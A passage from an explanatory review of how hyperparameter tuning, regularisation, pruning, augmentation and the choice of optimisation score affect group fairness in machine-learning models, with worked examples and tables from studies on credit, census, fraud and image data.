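where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the expected errors for the two groups on new data. The denominator allows for one group simply being harder to predict. A ratio above 1 means that training on the combined data has widened the gap.

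The two measures can disagree completely. In the 52/48 example, both the shared model and the separate models are wrong for 48% of each group. With no gap in error, the ratio is undefined and does not reflect the 100-point difference in predictions. In another example, half of each group has positive labels. Separate models are wrong for 10% of one group and 12% of the other, while a shared model is wrong for 10% and 20%. If the shared model makes as many false negatives as false positives in each group, it still predicts positive for half of each group, so the directional measure is zero. The ratio of the error gaps, however, is 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

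### Model capacity and easy cues

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used the directional measure to test how a network's settings affect amplification. They took standard image datasets and randomly assigned half of the classes to "positive" and the rest to "negative". They then inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative, to create two groups, inverted and normal, that had nothing to do with what the images showed.

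To create a bias, they inverted positive images with probability ½ − ε and negative images with probability ½ + ε. At ε = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. A network could then do fairly well just by checking for inversion, which is easy to detect. In a preliminary test, a network recognised inversion in 96% of CIFAR-100 images.

Networks amplified the bias at all intermediate values of ε. The amplification generally increased with ε until the bias was close to its maximum. This is the reverse of the 52/48 example, where a small difference leaves the most room for amplification. Hall's networks could use the object as well as the inversion, so a weak cue added little.

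Hall and colleagues then varied the network's capacity on CIFAR-100 in three ways, through its depth (8 to 110 layers), its width and its weight decay. Each time amplification followed a V shape. It was high for networks with very little capacity, fell to a minimum and rose again for the largest or least regularised ones. They suggest a different cause for each side of the V:

- **Too little capacity.** The network can use only features that are easy to extract, so it relies on the inversion.
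- **A great deal of capacity.** The network can extract both the object and the inversion. It uses the inversion to become more confident, which lowers its training error.

A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the highest test accuracy, but 0.00052 gave the least amplification. Developers who tuned only for accuracy would have regularised too weakly to minimise amplification, as the Wells Fargo argument predicts. The gap is small, though. Hall and colleagues spaced their values evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.01, and these two would be adjacent if they tried eight values. The conflict may be larger for depth and width, since accuracy kept rising up to the largest network they tried, well after amplification had started to increase.

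Training time had a stronger effect than either. At ε = 0.3, networks amplified the bias most early in training, when they quickly became accurate on images whose inversion matched the usual pattern but stayed poor on the exceptions. Amplification fell as they learned to recognise the objects, although it rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the size of the training steps. Stopping training early, a standard form of regularisation, could therefore have left the network at its most biased in this experiment.

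To check that the easy cue was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network predicted whether an image was inverted and the object determined the group. Early in training, the predictions were then less biased than the data. The researchers also blended two photographs into each image, one showing the class and one showing the group. Networks reduced the bias when the class photograph was more visible and began to amplify it as the group photograph became dominant.

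Models trained on credit data may well amplify bias, because default is hard to predict from an application form, while the form may contain many proxies for sex or race. But this is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only images with two classes and two groups. Hall and colleagues recommend choosing capacity, regularisation and training time to reduce amplification, using the validation procedure developers already use for accuracy. This requires knowing which group each person in the validation data belongs to.

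### What the theory of ridge regression predicts

Subramonian and colleagues, in a theory that they revised in 2025, derive the effects of size and regularisation mathematically. They study ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and penalises large weights. To vary the size of the model separately from the number of inputs, they first mix the *d* inputs into *m* random combinations, then fit one weight to each combination:

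minimise (1/*n*) × Σ (prediction − label)² + λ × Σ (weight)²

Here *n* is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. The random mixing makes the model a simplified stand-in for a neural network with *m* hidden units. The results depend on two ratios, that of inputs to training examples (*d*/*n*) and that of parameters to training examples (*m*/*n*).

Each group has its own spread of inputs, its own true relationship between inputs and labels, and its own level of random error in the labels, σ₁² or σ₂². When *n*, *d* and *m* are all large, the shared model's error for group *s* is approximately

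*R*ₛ ≈ *B*ₛ + *V*ₛ, with *V*ₛ = σ₁² × *c*₁ₛ + σ₂² × *c*₂ₛ

*B* and *V* are statistical bias and variance, as in the decomposition by Chen and colleagues. The coefficients *c* depend on the model's size, the penalty and the spread of the inputs. Each group's formula includes the label errors of both groups, so noisy labels for one group can make a shared model worse for the other.

The effect of the penalty λ depends on whether the model has more parameters than examples. Subramonian and colleagues showed this for two groups of equal size with equally noisy labels and 0.75 inputs per example. They treated training for a time *t* as roughly equivalent to a penalty of 1/*t*, so the results also apply to training time.

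| Parameters per example | Strong penalty or short training | Weak penalty or long training |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Ratio near 1 | Ratio usually rises above 1, then levels off |
| Close to 1 | Ratio near 1 | Ratio first falls below 1, then rises above it |
| Below 1 | Ratio near 1 | Ratio usually falls below 1, then levels off |

The very strong penalty in the first column is not recommended, because it pushes all weights towards zero. The shared and separate models then make nearly the same predictions, all of them poor.

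One parameter per example is a turning point because the model then has just enough freedom to match every label, but often needs extreme weights to do so, which magnify any errors in the labels. With 1,000 borrowers, a shared model reaches this point at 1,000 parameters. If half of the borrowers are in each group, the separate models have 500 examples each and reach it at 500. Their errors can therefore diverge at a size where the shared model is still stable, which lowers the ratio. Measured this way, bias can appear to shrink partly because the separate models got worse.

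The theory predicts the most amplification for large models when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples. A lender with 100,000 borrowers and 1,000 predictors has far more examples than inputs. An ordinary linear model on those data has 0.01 parameters per example, and the bias usually shrinks in that range. Deriving hundreds more predictors, as the bank does, would raise this ratio only slightly, but a large network or a model trained on a small portfolio would have far more parameters per example.

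Subramonian and colleagues also gave a minority group extraneous inputs that did not vary in the majority. As the share of these inputs grew, the minority's error peaked at more model sizes. Making the model larger did not always close the gap between the groups.

In a test on images, the shared model reduced the bias. Handwritten digits were coloured red or green at random, so colour revealed nothing about the digit, and convolutional networks were trained to separate 0–4 from 5–9. In the training set, 5% of the labels of red digits and 25% of the labels of green digits were flipped. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, and the difference grew during training. The shared network, trained on both colours, had similar errors for each because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples and apply them to the green ones.

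This worked because the same rule held for both groups and the wrong labels were random. Pooling data would help less if the groups followed different rules, like the salaried borrowers and farmers in the earlier example, or if the wrong labels came from prejudice, since those errors are not random.

The theory is also limited to inputs that roughly follow a normal distribution, with none missing, and to linear models. Models built on random combinations of inputs often cannot learn even a single unit of an ordinary neural network, and Subramonian and colleagues accept that some causes of amplification could differ in nonlinear networks. Boosted trees, which lenders often use, have no parameter count that fits easily into the formulas.

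### Higher averages and worse classes

The studies so far measure the difference between two groups. Other experiments show that a setting can raise average accuracy while sharply reducing accuracy on some kinds of case. Many involve data augmentation, in which developers train on altered copies of their images, such as random crops. Augmentation is a form of regularisation, and developers usually choose its strength by average validation accuracy.

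Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, 2022) trained a standard network on ImageNet with different amounts of cropping and averaged the results over 20 runs. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered it on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm could also carry over to new tasks. When they reused the network's internal features to identify 10,000 species of plants and animals, cropping during the original training cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

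Cropping hurts some classes more than others because it can remove the object that the label describes. Weight decay also had uneven effects, even though it doesn't depend on what an image shows. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, Balestriero and colleagues found that cropping failed to improve 4.5% of the classes, while weight decay failed to improve 30.3%. They observed a similar pattern with dropout. The weight decay result is more relevant to lending because developers can apply the same kind of penalty to almost any model.

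In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) found the same effect of cropping on three smaller datasets. In a dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy on sandals was highest (99.4%) when they cropped away 36% of each image. Accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when they cropped away only 10%, and was close to zero when they cropped away 43%. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, was less affected or responded differently.

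#### How much of the loss was real

ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if the picture shows several objects or fits two nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cropping experiment and scored it a second time with improved labels that allow more than one correct answer.

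With the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes by about 5 points. With the improved labels, accuracy on those classes fell by only about 1 point. The "barn spider" result disappeared, and accuracy on that class was highest with the strongest cropping. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the original labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced many of the remaining losses to confusion between two classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to label wheels as cars. About 53% of the confusions they studied were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between things that often appear together, and 16% were between classes that were practically the same. The last 10% were the most worrying because they were between objects with little in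 common, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

The explanation also led to a better remedy. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to help the harmed classes by not cropping their images, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the classes to which the model wrongly assigned other images. In the example, this means reducing it for cars rather than wheels.

| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 harmed classes |
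|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Reduced for 50 absorbing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose strong cropping for every class, although mild cropping is about five points more accurate on the classes that strong cropping harms. The targeted method recovers nearly half of that difference and lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

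The experiments show that a setting can look best on average and still be a poor choice for part of the data. They also show that faulty labels can make this harm look larger than it is. A lower score for barn spiders is not evidence of discrimination, though, because none of these classes is a protected group. A class is the answer the model has to give, while people in a protected group can receive any answer.

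### Pruning

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by deleting the weights that seem to matter least, usually those closest to zero. Hooker and colleagues had already shown experimentally that pruning can reduce accuracy on rare cases while leaving overall accuracy intact. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason and tested their explanation on groups of people.

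Researchers trained a network to classify the ethnicity of people in UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs. White people made up about 42% of the data, and a mixed category called "Others" about 7%. As the researchers deleted more of the network's weights, accuracy for White faces stayed steady and even rose slightly. Accuracy for "Others", which started lower, fell sharply.

Their explanation starts with an upper limit on how much pruning can increase a group's error:

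increase for group *a* ≤ ‖*g*ₐ‖ × *D* + ½ × κₐ × *D*² + smaller terms

*D* is the distance that pruning moves the network's parameters. *g*ₐ is the gradient of the group's average error, or how steeply that error changes as the parameters move, and κₐ measures how sharply the error curves. If the gradient is steep, even a small move can raise the group's error a lot.

Small groups tend to have steep gradients because of the way training ends. Training stops improving the model when the gradient of the total error reaches zero. With two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, this means

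*n*₁*g*₁ + *n*₂*g*₂ = 0, so ‖*g*₂‖ ÷ ‖*g*₁‖ = *n*₁ ÷ *n*₂

If the first group has 900 people and the second has 100, the second group's gradient is nine times as steep. The parameters have settled close to the values that suit the majority, and changing them would still help the minority. If a network fits every example perfectly, both gradients are close to zero and this part of the explanation no longer applies. The curvature can still differ between the groups, and Tran and colleagues connect high curvature to groups with many cases near the model's decision boundary.

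Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, tried to prevent the damage by limiting how far any group's loss of accuracy could exceed the loss across the whole dataset. After they removed 90% of a network's weights and retrained it in the usual way, the group "Others" had lost about 10 points more than the average on the training images. Their method reliably reduced such differences on training data, but it failed on new data, as did every other method they tested. Developers who use a constraint like this therefore need to check each group's accuracy on data the model has not seen.

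Developers prune models to save memory and computing time, not to improve accuracy. But they usually accept a pruned model if its overall accuracy has barely changed, and that check can miss a loss of accuracy for a group that makes up 7% of the data.

### Which settings matter for tabular data

*Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is much closer to the bank's situation. The researchers tested five common learners on tables of personal data, including census incomes and the German credit records. Their program searched for the configurations with the largest and smallest group gaps, keeping only those whose accuracy was no more than one point below what the software's default settings gave. They then used small decision trees to find which hyperparameters separated high-gap from low-gap configurations.

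For random forests, two hyperparameters stood out across all four datasets: the number of input variables each split can consider and the minimum share of the training data in each leaf. Gaps were larger when the forest could consider only a few variables per split, or when leaves had to be large. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest that large leaves hurt small groups because each leaf predicts its majority outcome. The same two hyperparameters mattered for single decision trees.

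Both are forms of regularisation, so in these cases constraining the model widened the gaps. This fits the low-capacity side of Hall's V and runs against the bank's concern that models are too flexible.

For logistic regression, the most important hyperparameter was the solver, the numerical method that finds the weights. The tolerance, which determines when the solver stops, was also often important. These results are surprising because logistic regression with a standard penalty has only one best solution, and every solver should reach it if run for long enough. Some runs may have stopped early, which would make this another effect of training time. For support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin, no hyperparameter had a consistent effect across datasets.

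The search is also a fairly direct test of whether tuning for accuracy widens gaps. The table compares the default settings with the most accurate configurations the program found. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, in percentage points. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Data and learner | Default accuracy | Default gap | Best accuracy | Gaps within one point of best accuracy |
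|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | 80.5% | 9.7 | 81.1% | 0.1 to 23.0 |
| Census, random forest | 84.0% | 5.4 | 85.7% | 7.5 to 23.0 |
| Census, decision tree | 80.2% | 3.3 | 84.9% | 5.5 to 18.1 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 74.4% | 17.1 | 77.2% | 1.5 to 14.5 |
| Credit, random forest | 74.0% | 11.6 | 79.2% | 1.9 to 9.8 |
| Credit, decision tree | 66.0% | 13.4 | 76.4% | 10.8 to 12.1 |

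On the census data, the bank's prediction holds for random forests and decision trees. Even the fairest of their most accurate configurations had a larger gap than the default. For logistic regression, a search for accuracy could have produced a gap anywhere from practically zero to 23 points.

The pattern is reversed on the credit data, where the most accurate configurations all had smaller gaps than the default, although for the two tree-based learners the difference is within the margin of error. These figures are also less reliable, because the researchers measured both accuracy and fairness on the same 250 applicants. With tens of thousands of configurations, some would have looked both accurate and fair by luck.

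## Choosing the score that the search optimises

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that configurations with nearly the same accuracy had widely different gaps between groups. A search that optimised a different score could therefore have selected a fairer model from the same data and configurations.

### How overall accuracy weighs a small group

Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, with each group weighted by its size:

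overall accuracy = (*n*_A × accuracy_A + *n*_B × accuracy_B) ÷ (*n*_A + *n*_B)

Suppose a validation set contains 9,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the search has tried two configurations.

| | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall accuracy | Wrong decisions (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First configuration | 91% | 76% | 89.5% | 810 + 240 = 1,050 |
| Second configuration | 90% | 84% | 89.4% | 900 + 160 = 1,060 |

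A search that optimises accuracy selects the first configuration because it makes ten fewer mistakes overall, with 90 fewer in group A and 80 more in group B. At these group sizes, one point of accuracy in group A affects overall accuracy as much as nine points in group B.

The search would instead choose the second configuration if it optimised either of two other scores. The simple average of the two groups' accuracies is 83.5% for the first configuration and 87% for the second, and the lower of the two accuracies is 76% for the first and 84% for the second.

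Accuracy still gives group B some weight. A configuration that did better on B and no worse on A would have higher overall accuracy, so the search would keep it. Group B loses out only when the available configurations trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other. The arithmetic can't show how often that happens in practice.

### Accuracy, log loss and AUC

Developers often tune for something other than accuracy. Log loss uses the model's probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily:

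log loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who repaid scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted.

The three scores can disagree even on four applicants, two of whom repaid. One model gives the two repayers a 90% and a 60% chance of repaying, and the two defaulters 55% and 10%. A second model gives both repayers 55% and both defaulters 45%. The cut-off for both models is 50%.

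| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 75% | 0.38 | 1 |
| Second model | 100% | 0.60 | 1 |

The second model has higher accuracy, the first has lower log loss, and their AUCs are equal. Log loss makes sense for a lender that sets interest rates by risk, while accuracy suits one that only approves or rejects applications.

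Neither alternative gives a small group more weight by design. Log loss is also an average over people, so group B contributes a tenth of the terms, although its share of the total penalty grows if the model is confidently wrong about its members. AUC is an average over pairs of people. If the same share of each group repaid, 81% of the pairs in the example would be two people from A, 18% would be one from each group, and only 1% would be two people from B. The model's ranking of B's members against one another therefore hardly affects AUC, though poor scores for B would also cause the model to rank some of the mixed pairs wrongly.

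AUC can also fail to show that a model puts one group at a disadvantage, even when developers calculate it for each group separately. If a model lowers the score of everyone in group B by the same amount, the ranking within B stays the same, so B's AUC doesn't change, but fewer people in B pass the cut-off.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found such disagreements in real data when they compared networks trained with and without differential privacy. On census income data, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. On employment data, where the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing, it widened the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap.

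### What tuning software looks for

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses learners and hyperparameters with little human input. *FairAutoML* (Wu and Wang, 2021) defines the usual AutoML task as finding the model with the lowest validation loss, and reports that little work in the field had considered fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) still describes selection by average accuracy or loss as conventional. It adds that companies rarely test a full range of fairness algorithms and mostly use general tools such as Ray Tune and Optuna to tune the models they already have.

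Developers optimise a single score more from habit than because of a technical limit. In 2021 researchers at Amazon released code that adds fairness limits to a search through AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML library, but a developer has to request the limit and supply the group labels. Similarly, an AI agent that tunes models for a developer would have no reason to measure anything else if its instructions named only one score. Neither paper tested such agents, so their default behaviour remains an open question.

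### A fraud model tuned for recall

The most detailed evidence from a bank comes from *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), which used more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts in the European Union, collected over six months. About one in 100 was fraudulent, typically because someone used a stolen or invented identity to get an account and run up its credit line.

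The bank's score was recall, the share of fraudulent applications that the model catches. The model could wrongly refuse at most 5% of honest applicants. Cruz and colleagues measured fairness by comparing these wrongful refusals across age groups:

fairness = lowest false positive rate of any age group ÷ highest false positive rate of any age group

A value of 100% means honest applicants of every age face the same risk of refusal. At 33%, the model might refuse 2% of honest applicants in one age group and 6% in another.

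The search could choose among five learners (boosted trees, random forests, single decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks), their hyperparameters, and three ways of removing some of the honest applications from the training data. Cruz and colleagues ran three ordinary searches and four fairness-aware ones 15 times each, with equal computing budgets, and trained more than 10,000 models. TPE in the table is a form of Bayesian optimisation. The figures are averages on test data not used in the search.

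| Search | Recall | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Fair random search | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Fair TPE | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Fairband (fair Hyperband, equal weights) | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| FB-auto (Fairband, automatic weights) | 64.0% | 74.2% |

The ordinary searches all reached about the same recall, and all returned models that wrongly refused one age group at least twice as often as another. Compared with Hyperband, FB-auto more than doubled fairness but caught 4.4 fewer frauds in every 100.

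According to Cruz and colleagues, the bank would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older people with FB-auto's model than with Hyperband's. The dataset's size and fraud rate imply that it would also approve roughly 37 more fraudulent applications a month. FB-auto's model may also wrongly refuse more younger applicants, because both models had the same 5% limit on wrongful refusals. If both reached it, FB-auto's model refused fewer honest older people but about that many more honest younger ones.

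TPE and Hyperband, which choose configurations more cleverly than random search, gained less than half a point of recall over it and lost about ten points of fairness. The Wells Fargo argument would predict this loss, because optimising one score harder should do more harm to the property being neglected. But Cruz and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, and it did not recur on the three public datasets they also tried. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, Hyperband's models were fairer than those from random search (51.2% against 43.4%). On the other two datasets, the fairness results of the three ordinary searches were within about three points of one another.

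Fairness-aware search improved fairness on all three public datasets, where the performance score was precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Compared with Hyperband, FB-auto raised fairness from 35% to 87% on requests for school funding, while precision fell by about three points. On census incomes, fairness rose from 54% to 91% and precision fell by about seven points. On COMPAS, fairness rose from 51% to 90% and precision fell by about four points.

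Four of the five researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. They describe the bank's dataset as private, although a footnote links to data and model files online. The study is good evidence that a search that optimises recall can select a model that treats age groups very differently, even when fairer models are available. It doesn't measure bias amplification, because it compares the models with one another and doesn't check whether they widen a difference already in the data.

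### Three ways to put fairness into the search

A fairness-aware search scores each configuration on a fairness measure as well as on predictive performance. This adds little computation, because both measures use the same validation predictions. The developer needs group labels for the validation data, but the finished model can make decisions without them. The three common methods differ in when somebody decides how much performance to give up for fairness.

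#### A weighted sum

Cruz and colleagues combine the two goals into one number:

*g*(λ) = α × performance(λ) + (1 − α) × fairness(λ)

Here λ is a configuration and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on performance. If fairness is defined as 100% minus the accuracy gap between groups A and B, the first configuration has a fairness of 85% and the second 94%. With α = 0.5, the first scores 87.25% and the second 91.7%, so the search now keeps the second. It would keep the first only if α were above about 0.99.

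Equal weights look neutral, but they assume that a point of recall is worth exactly as much as a point of the fairness measure. In the fraud study they pushed Fairband to a recall of 52.6%, which a bank might well refuse to accept. FB-auto sets the weight by a rule instead:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5

The averages cover the configurations the search has just evaluated. If those configurations average 60% recall and 30% fairness, α is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.60) + 0.5 = 0.35, and fairness gets nearly two thirds of the weight. In the early rounds, models train on little data and perform poorly, so the rule gives performance more weight. As the models improve, the rule shifts weight to fairness. The final choice uses the averages over every configuration the search sampled.

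The rule spares developers a decision, but it doesn't reflect anyone's view of what fairness is worth. Adding useless configurations to the search would lower average performance, which would raise α and change how much unfairness the bank tolerates. Cruz and colleagues suggest setting α another way when a better basis is available, such as the amount an organisation is willing to pay to avoid one wrongful refusal in the disadvantaged group.

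#### A limit on unfairness

The second method sets a limit first and then looks for the best performance within it. If the accuracy gap between groups A and B may be at most ten points, the first configuration is out and the second wins whatever its overall accuracy. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, build such a limit into the step where the search picks its next configuration:

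value of trying *x* = EI(*x*) × P(*c*(*x*) ≤ ε)

EI(*x*) is the expected improvement over the best acceptable configuration so far, *c*(*x*) is the group gap and ε is the limit on that gap. The program predicts both performance and gap from the configurations it has already tried. Until it finds a configuration that meets the limit, it chooses configurations only by how likely they are to meet it.

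They tested the method on census incomes, German credit records and COMPAS, with a limit of five percentage points on the difference in positive predictions between groups. In one run on the census data, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept returning to accurate random forests that exceeded the limit and never found one within it. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everybody. The constrained search found a more accurate forest within the limit, and on average it reached its best result about five times as fast as random search. If the limit is known in advance, the constrained search also beats searches that map every trade-off, because those use much of their budget on models that exceed the limit.

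The hyperparameters that control regularisation usually had the largest effect on the gap. Perrone and colleagues suggest that regularisation shrinks the weight a model puts on a protected trait and related variables. Extreme regularisation produces a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, which meets every fairness criterion they used but is useless. Their finding seems to conflict with Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues' finding that random forests had wider gaps when leaves had to be large. One reason may be that Perrone and colleagues looked mainly at differences in positive predictions and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues at differences in true positive rates.

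Perrone and colleagues report results on the same validation data that guided the search. These results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new data, since a search can overfit a fairness measure as well as an accuracy score.

#### The set of best trade-offs

The third method leaves the decision until after the search. The search returns the Pareto front, which is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without losing on the other. Both configurations for groups A and B belong to it, because the first has the higher overall accuracy and the second has the smaller gap. Somebody then has to pick one, knowing that the second is 0.1 points less accurate but has a gap nine points smaller.

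Near the top of the accuracy range, choosing a fairer model often means giving up little accuracy. In an earlier study of census incomes, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of models. They found one that was 44.8% fairer by their measure than the most accurate model, but a search for accuracy alone would have rejected it because it was 0.8% less accurate.

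#### Where tuning runs out

Tuning hyperparameters can't remove every source of unfairness. Wu and Wang ran an AutoML program for four hours on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, limiting the difference in positive prediction rates between groups to one percentage point. When the program could choose among seven learners, the only models within the limit predicted very badly. When it could use only XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, it found no models within the limit.

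They then repeated the search and trained a second version of each model with exponentiated gradient, a method that retrains a model many times, adjusting how heavily it penalises different errors until the gap is small. This produced models that stayed within the limit and predicted reasonably well. Some of these training runs took 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones, so Wu and Wang designed a program that decides during the search when the extra computation is worthwhile.

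Fairness-aware search is still useful when such methods are available. When Cruz and colleagues added exponentiated gradient to the options in the fraud study, FB-auto chose ordinary boosted trees in all 15 runs. Methods like exponentiated gradient also have their own settings, which developers have to tune.

### Fairness at no cost in accuracy

The bank-account study suggests that making a model fairer reduces its accuracy. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) asked how much fairer a developer can make a model without losing any accuracy. They first tuned an ordinary neural network for accuracy, then looked for the fairest network that was at least as accurate on the development (validation) data.

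The candidates came from two fairness methods. One adds a penalty to the training loss when positive predictions differ between groups, treating combinations such as Black women as separate groups. The other trains a second network to predict people's protected traits from the first network's output, and penalises the first network when those predictions are correct. In both, a hyperparameter sets the penalty's strength. Islam and colleagues tuned it with all the others, which meant 960 candidates for each method, compared with 96 for the ordinary network.

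The table gives test results for the second method, which had the highest accuracy on three of the four datasets and tied on the fourth. The gap is the difference in positive predictions, in percentage points.

| Data and groups | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary gap | Fair method's accuracy | Fair method's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68.8% | 14.5 | 69.4% | 2.6 |
| Census income, by sex | 85.4% | 18.4 | 85.6% | 14.9 |
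| Bank marketing, by age | 89.7% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 0.8 |
| Patient records, by age | 86.0% | 39.7 | 86.4% | 38.9 |

Fairness could be improved somewhat on every dataset without losing accuracy, but the improvement was large only on COMPAS. Even there, the gap by race nearly closed, but the gap between Black women and everyone else fell only from 17.7 to 15.6 points.

Islam and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the fairness penalty acts as regularisation, so it can reduce overfitting and improve accuracy on new data. Their ordinary networks overfitted more on COMPAS than on the other datasets, which is consistent with the larger gain there. Second, several models may make the same number of mistakes but on different people, so a developer can pick the one that spreads its mistakes more evenly.

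Searching all the hyperparameters together mattered. In a version that needed less computation, they kept the ordinary network's settings and varied only the strength of the penalty. On the development data for COMPAS, only one network matched the ordinary one's accuracy and was fairer on most measures, and on the census and bank data none did. A developer who tunes for accuracy first and adds a fairness penalty afterwards may therefore conclude that fairness requires giving up accuracy, when a joint search would have found some improvement in fairness without that loss.

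#### A search over network designs

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to the architecture of a face-recognition network, meaning how its layers are built and connected. The researchers first trained 29 existing architectures with various training settings, in 355 runs, on two large collections of celebrity photographs with equal numbers of men and women.

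A network of this kind recognises a person by placing photographs of the same face close together. For each photograph, Dooley and colleagues counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. They averaged these counts separately for men and women, and called the difference the group gap. Among networks with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and gap was only 0.11 in the CelebA photo collection and 0.29 in VGGFace2. Error rate was therefore a weak predictor of the gap, although the networks with the lowest error rates on VGGFace2 also had small gaps.

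They then searched jointly for low error and a small gap, varying the three operations in the network's repeating block (729 combinations), the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate. On CelebA's test images, the resulting networks had error rates of 3% to 4%, and they had both lower error and a smaller gap than every existing network whose error was below 10%.

Dooley and colleagues compared architectures on the same photographs, so their experiments show that architecture affects the gap but can't show how much of it comes from the photographs. This does not establish their conclusion that bias is inherent in neural architectures. The result is still encouraging for tuning, since a search that measured both accuracy and fairness did not have to sacrifice one for the other.

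### When tuning for accuracy serves small groups well

The largest comparison on tabular data suggests the opposite of the fraud study. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including census incomes, COMPAS and German credit records. They divided each dataset into four groups by two traits, usually race and sex, and recorded each model's accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

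Some of the methods pursue fairness or robustness directly. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, trains a network to reduce the loss for the worst-served part of the data instead of the average loss. Ordinary tree ensembles (random forests and boosted trees) just minimise average error. Yet on every dataset, the best tree ensemble matched or beat the fairness and robustness methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups. In the two cases where a fairness or robustness method had higher worst-group accuracy, the difference was small enough to be chance.

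The headline comparison uses each method's best result from anywhere in its search, which a developer who tunes for accuracy might miss. But Gardner and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy for tree ensembles depended little on which measure they used to select the model. It varied much more for the special methods, where a model that did well on one measure could do badly on another. The tree-ensemble result is direct evidence that tuning for accuracy doesn't have to harm small groups. On tabular data, the configuration with the best average often seems to work well for every group.

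However, the comparison varies both the learner and the objective. Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't work with the usual training methods for trees, so Gardner and colleagues applied it to neural networks, which tend to do worse on tabular data. The results show that the choice of learner can matter more than the choice of objective, but the objective may still make a difference to a given learner.

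The fraud study and this one also measured different things. A model that wrongly refuses 2% of honest younger people and 6% of honest older people has a fairness ratio of 33%. Because nearly all applicants are honest, its accuracy for the two groups would be close to 98% and 94%. Gardner and colleagues would record an accuracy gap of about four percentage points, while Cruz and colleagues would record a threefold difference in wrongful refusals. Both are correct, and the second is closer to what an older applicant experiences.

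#### Tuning with privacy noise

Developers usually train a network with differential privacy by clipping each example's influence and adding noise. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this hurt some groups more than others. Developers also often reuse hyperparameters that worked for an ordinary model. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that this reuse caused much of the harm, and that tuning the private model itself could remove it.

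Demelius and colleagues tested the suggestion on six datasets, with up to 384 configurations each. Tuning the private model for performance always improved its overall performance. It significantly reduced the accuracy gap on three datasets, but eliminated the extra gap caused by privacy only on COMPAS. On the employment data, it improved none of the fairness measures.

So tuning for accuracy did not reliably repair the damage, but it was better for fairness than reusing old settings. On several datasets, the less accurate configurations also had larger accuracy gaps. Demelius and colleagues therefore expect little further benefit from adding fairness to the search, though they did not test this directly. A model held back by clipping and noise can often improve for every group at once. The expectation may not apply to flexible models without privacy noise, where scores may rise for other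 reasons.

#### Benchmarks from 2026

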